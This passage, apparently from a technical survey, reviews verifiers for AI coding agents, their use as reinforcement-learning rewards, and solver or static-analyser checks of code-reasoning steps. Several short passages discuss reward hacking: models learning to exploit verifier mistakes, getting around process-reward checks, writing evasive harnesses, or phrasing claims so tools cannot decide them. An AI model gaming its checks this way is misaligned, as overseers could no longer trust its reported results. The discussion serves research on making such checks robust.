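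The verifier in *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is given the reference patch. It writes two to four questions about the fix, sends an agent to find evidence in the project for each one, and then scores the new patch. A larger model wrote the training examples, and the team kept only those whose verdict matched the test result. Zeng and colleagues say this filtering teaches the verifier to reason step by step and not to rely on lucky matches. But the filter checks only the verdict, so an example with false claims about the code stays in if its verdict is right.

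The table compares how well the three systems separate correct patches from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Verifier | Sees a reference patch | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM | no | 0.75 to 0.78 |
| Agentic Rubrics | no | 0.89 |
| Dockerless, Python projects | yes | 0.81 |
| Dockerless, several languages | yes | 0.72 |

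These figures aren't a ranking of the systems, because each team scored different patches. Even the system with the highest figure scores a wrong patch above a right one in about 11% of comparisons. Exploring the project helped less than one might expect. Dockerless still reached 0.78 on the Python projects without any questions or evidence.

### Using the scores as rewards

A verifier that selects well can still be a bad source of rewards. Shum and colleagues compared two early verifiers that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. In reinforcement learning, one led to steady improvement, while training with the other collapsed. The verifier that worked better in training had a higher AUC (by 0.095), and its scores were about three times closer to actual success rates. This fits how the scores are used, since selection depends only on which attempt scores highest,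 while training uses the score of every attempt. But a comparison of only two verifiers can't show which property mattered.

When the finished SWE-RM was used for training, the reward for each attempt was its verifier score, plus 1 if it passed the tests or minus 0.5 if the agent didn't finish. Because the verifier score lies between 0 and 1, a failing patch could never earn more than a passing one. The model trained this way scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone. A model trained only on the verifier's score improved quickly at first but then levelled off. On four other benchmarks, it scored about the same as the model trained on test results, with 33.0% against 33.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, for example. Training with a poorly calibrated verifier gave only 21.0% on that benchmark.

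Zeng's team also trained a model with rewards from Dockerless alone and compared it with other rewards.

| Source of rewards | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSWE verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Running the tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Dockerless's final scores come close to those from running the tests, as Zeng and colleagues conclude, but running the tests added only 0.4 to 3.6 points. Even the DeepSWE verifier, which added nothing, finished within 4 points of the tests. Training lasted only 50 steps, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained for longer would learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Still, the model didn't collapse as the one trained on PRM scores for hard mathematics did. The reference patch may have helped by making empty or evasive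 answers easy to tell apart from a real fix.

Neither Ugare and Chandra nor Raghavendra and colleagues used their verifiers as rewards, although both papers suggest it.

### When test results are the ground truth

All five teams measured success by whether patches passed tests, and SWE-RM and Dockerless also used test results in training. The five teams' figures therefore provide little evidence about properties that the tests don't cover. Ugare and Chandra build this limit into their definition of equivalence, and their template restricts the agent to edge cases that existing tests exercise.

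Suppose two patches fix some other problem in the file that contains `store`, and only one of them also lowers the cap from 16 to 15. If every test copies a short string, the patches are equivalent by this definition. An agent that noticed the out-of-bounds write and answered "not equivalent" would be wrong, even though someone reviewing the code for safety would want that answer.

A checklist can catch problems that tests miss. In one case, matplotlib crashed when saving a figure that contained a small inset plot. A patch by Qwen3-32B avoided the crash by giving the inset a size of zero when the program lacked the information to draw it. The patch passed every test, but the saved figure's layout ignored the inset, which violated the checklist's criteria for the inset's size and position.

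Some of these objections aren't useful. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. GPT-5 judged 46% of the failed criteria not useful, for instance because they required one particular way of fixing the bug. GPT-5 had also scored the patches, so this isn't an independent check. The developers' own patches averaged only 0.82 on Sonnet's checklists, which is another sign that some criteria are too strict.

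Checklist scores can also hide a serious failure, as averaged step scores can. If a checklist's weights add up to 40, a patch that fails one essential criterion with a weight of 3 and meets all the others scores 0.925. A team concerned about memory safety would have to make it a requirement separate from the score.

Most of these results are also for Python, which, unlike C, normally raises an error when a program reads past the end of a list. The closest evidence on C is from Zeng and colleagues, who compared models trained on work done with and without each project's own environment. The share of problems solved by models trained without it was 13.3 points lower in C and 7.0 points lower in Rust, with little difference in most other common languages. Zeng's team suspects the missing compiler messages are the reason. The comparison measured how well models write patches, but a verifier that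 only reads C code doesn't get those messages either.

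## Which reasoning steps can a solver or static analyser check?

An agent filling in a written template for reasoning about code can enter a guess where the template calls for a trace, because no software checks the entries. Several teams have built systems that check some of these entries. A language model translates a claim about the program into a formal statement, and a deterministic tool, such as a static analyser or a solver like Z3, checks whether the statement holds.

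Unlike a test run, a solver or static analyser can cover every input. But its result applies to the formal statement it checks, which may not match the original reasoning step or program.

### Two obligations

Sistla and colleagues divide the checking of an argument about code into two obligations:

1. The code implies the agent's claims.
2. The agent's claims imply the conclusion.

An argument that meets both is correct. Their system checks only the second obligation and leaves the first to future work.

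A language model rewrites the agent's explanation as facts in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from given ones by fixed rules. A Datalog engine called Soufflé then applies the rules. One of the paper's examples is a five-line program that should only ever pass 0 to `output`:

```c
int a = 0;
int d = 2;
output(d);
int c = a;
output(c);
```

The correct facts are that `a` is zero, `d` is not zero, `c` is a copy of `a`, and the program passes `d` and `c` to `output`. Under the rules, these facts imply that a non-zero value reaches `output`, so the program is unsafe.

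Suppose the agent misreads the second line and records `d` as zero. The rules no longer derive any danger, so the program passes as safe. The second obligation still holds, because a program in which `d` was zero would be safe. Only a comparison with the code would expose the mistake. Leaving out the fact about `d` would have the same effect, since a program passes whenever the rules derive no danger.

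Sistla's team first tested the method on 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. To pass, an explanation had to supply facts showing that a value is uninitialised in one place, flows to another, and is used there. If any of these facts is missing, the tool returns "don't know".

The agent explained each of the 20 bugs five times, and human reviewers judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The tool confirmed only 18 of the 88, mainly because the translating model had left facts out. Pooling the facts from five translations raised this to 36, and 13 of the bugs then had at least one confirmed explanation.

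The tool confirmed none of the 12 invalid explanations, but a sample this small can't rule out a false acceptance rate of around 20%. The published condition requires only that a suitable chain exist, so an extra fact can complete a chain but never break one. A false fact therefore makes an explanation more likely to pass, contrary to Sistla and colleagues' argument that pooling is safe because the formal check will catch any inconsistency.

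In the second test, the agent had to judge whether two versions of some code were equivalent. It was wrong on 8 of 20 questions, and the tool caught 6 of these errors. In one case, the new version set a cache's size before checking that memory allocation had succeeded, while the old version set it after the check. The agent assumed that the calling code would handle the difference. The extracted facts already showed that the order had changed, so the tool could show that they contradicted the agent's answer.

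The tool caught some of the other errors because its rules are conservative. It treats two function calls as equal only if they have the same function name and equal arguments, so it rejected the agent's guess that `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` are opposites. It also rejected a correct answer about a `switch` statement rewritten as a series of `if` statements. The tool classified only 3 of the 20 pairs as equivalent, although 8 were. A tool that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught the same 6 errors and been right on 12 pairs, compared with 15 for Sistla's tool. However, the team had chosen 15 of the 20 pairs because the tool's rules could handle them.

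### From a sentence to a solver's verdict

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, describe a real bug in an Android audio driver that shows what can go wrong in translation. Simplified further, the code looks like this:

```c
int items[16];

int put(long *v) {
    if (v[0] > 16) return -1;
    int n = v[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++) items[i] = v[i];
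    return 0;
}
```

A reviewer might write: "After the check, `n` is at most 16, so `i` never exceeds 15 and every write lands inside `items`." To test this claim, we ask a solver for a counterexample, meaning values that obey the code and still put a write past the end of the array. With v standing for `v[0]`, the query is

v ≤ 16, n = v, 1 ≤ i, i < n, i ≥ 16

The first, second and fourth conditions limit i to 15, which contradicts the last. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no counterexample exists, so the claim appears to hold for every input.

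However, the function is not safe. `v[0]` is a 64-bit `long` and `n` is a 32-bit `int`, so on common compilers the assignment keeps only the lowest 32 bits. Suppose the caller passes −4,294,967,279, which is 17 − 2³². This number is negative, so it passes the check, but its lowest 32 bits are 17. The loop then runs until `i` is 16 and writes to `items[16]`, one slot past the end.

The translation dropped the conversion from `long` to `int`. The solver's proof is valid, but for a different program in which `n` always equals `v[0]`. Replacing n = v with "n is the lowest 32 bits of v, read as a signed number" makes the query satisfiable. One solution is the input above with n = 17 and i = 16, which a developer can use directly as a test.

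Some translation errors are less dangerous. If the query left out the check on `v[0]`, the solver would also consider runs that the program rejects, which could cause a false alarm but couldn't hide a bug. A translation can produce a false proof only if it excludes runs the program can make, for instance by setting n equal to v or by assuming that `v[0]` is never negative. Such an assumption is hard to notice in prose, since the reviewer's sentence doesn't mention types. An earlier language-model filter and human reviewers had both overlooked this bug.

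### When the model writes the query

*Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to filter warnings from static analysers. A typical warning reports that a null pointer can get from one line to another that uses it. If the conditions on the path between those lines contradict each other, no run can take that path and the warning is a false alarm.

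Their system, LLM4PFA, goes through the functions on the path one at a time:

1. It collects the conditions that a run must meet to get through the function without returning early.
2. A language model works out which values the variables and function results in those conditions can have, looking up other functions where necessary.
3. The model translates the conditions and ranges into a script for Z3.
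4. If Z3 finds a contradiction, the system discards the warning. Otherwise it moves on to the next function.

Du's team hand-labelled 364 warnings about the Linux kernel and two other large C projects. Using GPT-4o-mini, LLM4PFA filtered out 72% of the false alarms about null pointers, 86% of those about buffer overflows and 96% of those about memory used after its release. It kept 42 of the 45 real bugs. But all 45 involved null pointers, so in the other two categories, a filter that discarded every warning would have removed all the false alarms without losing a real bug.

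The system discarded one real bug because it extracted the path's conditions incorrectly. A variant that translated all the conditions at once kept the warning about this bug, but only because solving failed and the system keeps a warning when that happens. The variant's scripts failed often, and it filtered out far fewer false alarms.

Z3 guarantees only that the formulas contradict each other. The ranges in those formulas come from the model's reading of the code, and the prompt includes an instruction to consider what functions do "based on their names". Sistla's agent misjudged `has_value()` by doing this. The sample output in the prompt declares numbers with Z3's `Int` type, which has no size limit. A script like this would repeat the mistake in the audio driver example unless the model added the 32-bit conversion itself.

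### Giving the analyser the real code

EVIDENT, built by Li and colleagues, checks warnings with Eva, a sound static analyser for C in the Frama-C platform, so no model has to translate the program into formulas. Eva analyses the driver's own code, including its types, and works out the possible values at each point. Analysing a whole kernel this way would take too long, so a language model writes a harness, a small C program that sets up the objects the driver needs and calls the relevant function. EVIDENT discards a warning only if Eva proves that the reported error can't occur in the harness. Otherwise it keeps the warning, though the bug may not be real.

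The risk is that the harness leaves out the runs that trigger the bug. For the audio driver, a model might limit `v[0]` to values between 0 and 16 because those are the normal ones, and Eva would then correctly find no error. EVIDENT therefore requires the harness to give each numeric input the full range of its C type. Software also checks every harness for three kinds of mistake that the team had seen:

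- The setup code narrows an input before calling the driver. One harness returned early if an index was too large, which removed exactly the values that the warning was about.
- The analysis never reaches the line in the warning. In one harness, an object had the wrong layout, so Eva stopped at an earlier error.
- The analysis skips part of the reported path. One harness left a callback function empty, and the driver took a different route to the same line.

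If a harness fails a check, the model gets the result and tries again. Li and colleagues tested the system on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were real bugs. The table shows the results with GPT-5.5. BugLens is an earlier filter in which a language model makes the decision, and Codex is a general coding agent.

| Method | Who makes the decision | False alarms filtered, of 160 | Real bugs lost, of 40 |
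|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens | model | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | model | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid losing bugs | model | 123 | 11 |
| Harness with inputs chosen by the model, no checks | Eva | 116 | 9 |
| Harness with full input ranges, no checks | Eva | 99 | 1 |
| Full EVIDENT | Eva | 102 | 0 |
| Full EVIDENT's harnesses and Eva's results | model | 98 | 4 |

Real bugs were missed even with a sound analyser. When the model could choose the input values, Eva's proofs hid nine real bugs, eight because the model had made the inputs too narrow. In the setup in the last row, the model had Eva's results but still discarded four real bugs, three because it got C's integer rules wrong.

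The full system also lost no bugs with three other models, although it filtered out fewer false alarms. But losing none of 40 bugs is compatible with a loss rate of up to about 7%. All but one of the real bugs came from the same detector, and the team had debugged its three checks on these 200 warnings, using harnesses from a different model. The checks don't prove that a harness preserves every run that matters. Users still have to trust the harness and the simplified versions of kernel functions that EVIDENT supplies.

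With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT failed to filter out 58 false alarms. In 22 of them, the code contained the necessary safety check, but Eva wasn't precise enough to use it. In 21, a simplified function had lost information that the proof needed.

EVIDENT checks a conclusion about the code without using the model's written argument. To check the argument too, a team would have to give the analyser each of the argument's claims, for example by inserting the assertion `n <= 16` after the assignment in `put`. Eva could not prove that assertion, because its analysis accounts for the conversion.

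### Fixed rules for informal evidence

Some questions depend on documentation or security notices, which a solver can't use. In two 2026 papers, both called *Agentic Interpretation*, a language model gathers such evidence but must follow fixed rules for recording it.

Mitchell and Wang (2026) attach claims to points in the program. For each claim, a model rates the supporting and the refuting evidence as absent, weak or strong. When a rating changes, software sends the model back to the claims that depend on it. Their invented example is a payment program that uses a parser whose source code isn't available. A general look at the documentation weakly supports the claim that the parser is safe. The model then notices that no later code checks the parsed data, searches for that specific danger and finds a published vulnerability, which counts as strong refuting evidence.

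The analysis must end because ratings can only rise, and each claim has two ratings that can each rise at most twice. The seven claims in the example therefore allow at most 28 increases. The ratings can still be wrong. If the model mistakenly records strong support for a claim, later evidence can't lower that rating and can only raise the rating against the claim. Mitchell and Wang also propose rating evidence separately by how thoroughly it has been checked, so that a model's confident opinion isn't mistaken for a verified fact. They had not yet implemented or tested the framework.

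He and colleagues built a system called AgInt. The model proposes entries for a record, and ordinary software decides whether to admit each entry, what grade it gets and when the record is complete enough for a verdict. An entry with only prose is graded "filled", one that refers to an existing line of code is "cited", and one based on a run the software carried out itself is "witnessed". The software blocks a verdict that a patch is good if the record contains a failing outcome or lacks a required analysis.

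These rules helped the open-weight model GLM-5 reject more bad patches without running code. On SWE-bench-Live, its F1 score for rejections rose from 0.256 to 0.543. The rules prevent a verdict from contradicting the record, but the model can still misread a line and base its verdict on that mistake.

The "witnessed" grade gives a stronger guarantee. When He and colleagues allowed execution, AgInt reproduced 293 of 475 suspected null-pointer errors, compared with 253 for an ordinary agent that could run commands. AgInt also reproduced 62 of 117 suspected resource leaks, compared with 58 for the ordinary agent. Each success confirms that a bad input exists, but no single input can confirm that code is safe.

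### Using the verdicts as rewards

A verifiable process reward scores a reasoning step with a deterministic check instead of a learned model. *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey by Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), describes interpreters, solvers, execution traces and process rewards as ways to check reasoning expressed as code. The open problems it lists include verifying what running the code cannot show. The print-statement checkpoints in *StepCodeReasoner* are verifiable process rewards in which the Python interpreter checks claims about one input.

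For claims about all inputs, the two obligations offer a way to design such a reward. In this example, the earlier loop always leaves `a` at 6, and the next line writes to `buf[a]`, where `buf` has 16 slots. The table applies both obligations to four possible claims about `a`.

| Claimed range | Follows from the code | Proves that the write is in bounds |
|---|---|---|
| [6, 6] | yes | yes |
| [4, 10] | yes | yes |
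| [8, 10] | no | yes |
| [−∞, ∞] | yes | no |

Rewarding only the first obligation has the same weakness as labelling only soundness, since [−∞, ∞] would earn the reward. Rewarding only the second would accept [8, 10], which is false but would make the write safe if it were true. Requiring both leaves only the two useful ranges. In a longer argument, the tool could check each claim against the code, then check once whether the claims together prove the conclusion. The step rewards would count only if that final proof succeeded, much as *ReCode* counts its reasoning score only when the program passes its tests.

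A solver or static analyser will sometimes be unable to decide whether a claim is true. If undecided claims earned no reward, a model would learn to avoid true claims that the tool can't prove, even when the argument needs them. If they earned full reward, the model would learn to make claims that are too hard to check. Excluding undecided claims from training would avoid both incentives, but the model might then learn to put doubtful claims in a form the tool can't decide.

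Training could also make the translation less reliable. If the model writes a sentence and its formal version, and only the formal version affects the reward, nothing keeps the sentence accurate. The description of the program should therefore come from a compiler or an analyser, not from the model in training. EVIDENT would also need more protection, since Li and colleagues assume that the model tries to write a fair harness and exclude deliberate evasion from their scope. That assumption may not hold during reinforcement learning, because models trained on process reward model scores have learned to get around a check without anyone intending it.

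Sistla and colleagues suggest training models to write explanations that are easier to verify, or asking for a revision when verification fails, but tested neither idea. Du's and Li's teams likewise evaluated their systems as filters for warnings, not as sources of rewards.

### Steps that remain out of reach

When a step depends on library code that nobody can read, a tool can still check a conditional version of the step. For example, it might prove that a write is in bounds *if* the library never returns more than 16. Someone then has to find evidence for the condition, perhaps in the documentation, which may be out of date. The conditional version is still better than the original step because it distinguishes what the code implies from what the reviewer has assumed about the library.

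Claims about intent, such as what the developer who wrote `store` meant the cap to do, can't be made conditional in this way. If a comment or specification describes the intent, a tool can check whether the code matches it, but a person must first decide that the description still reflects what the developers want.

A solver can partly test whether a premise is relevant. If a proof still succeeds without the premise, the argument didn't need it. This test doesn't show whether a line is the best place to start looking for a bug, or whether an explanation will help the programmer.

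Formal tools also need someone to state the property to prove. Sistla and colleagues assume that the user supplies it, which is fairly easy for memory errors and much harder for open questions such as whether a change fixes a bug. Suppose a developer corrects `store` by lowering the cap to 15. An analyser can now prove that every write lands inside `buf`. But if a caller passes a 20-character file name with its length, the function keeps only the first 15 characters, and the program may then open the wrong file. The proof of memory safety is still correct, but it doesn't cover this error because nobody specified that the file name must be kept whole.
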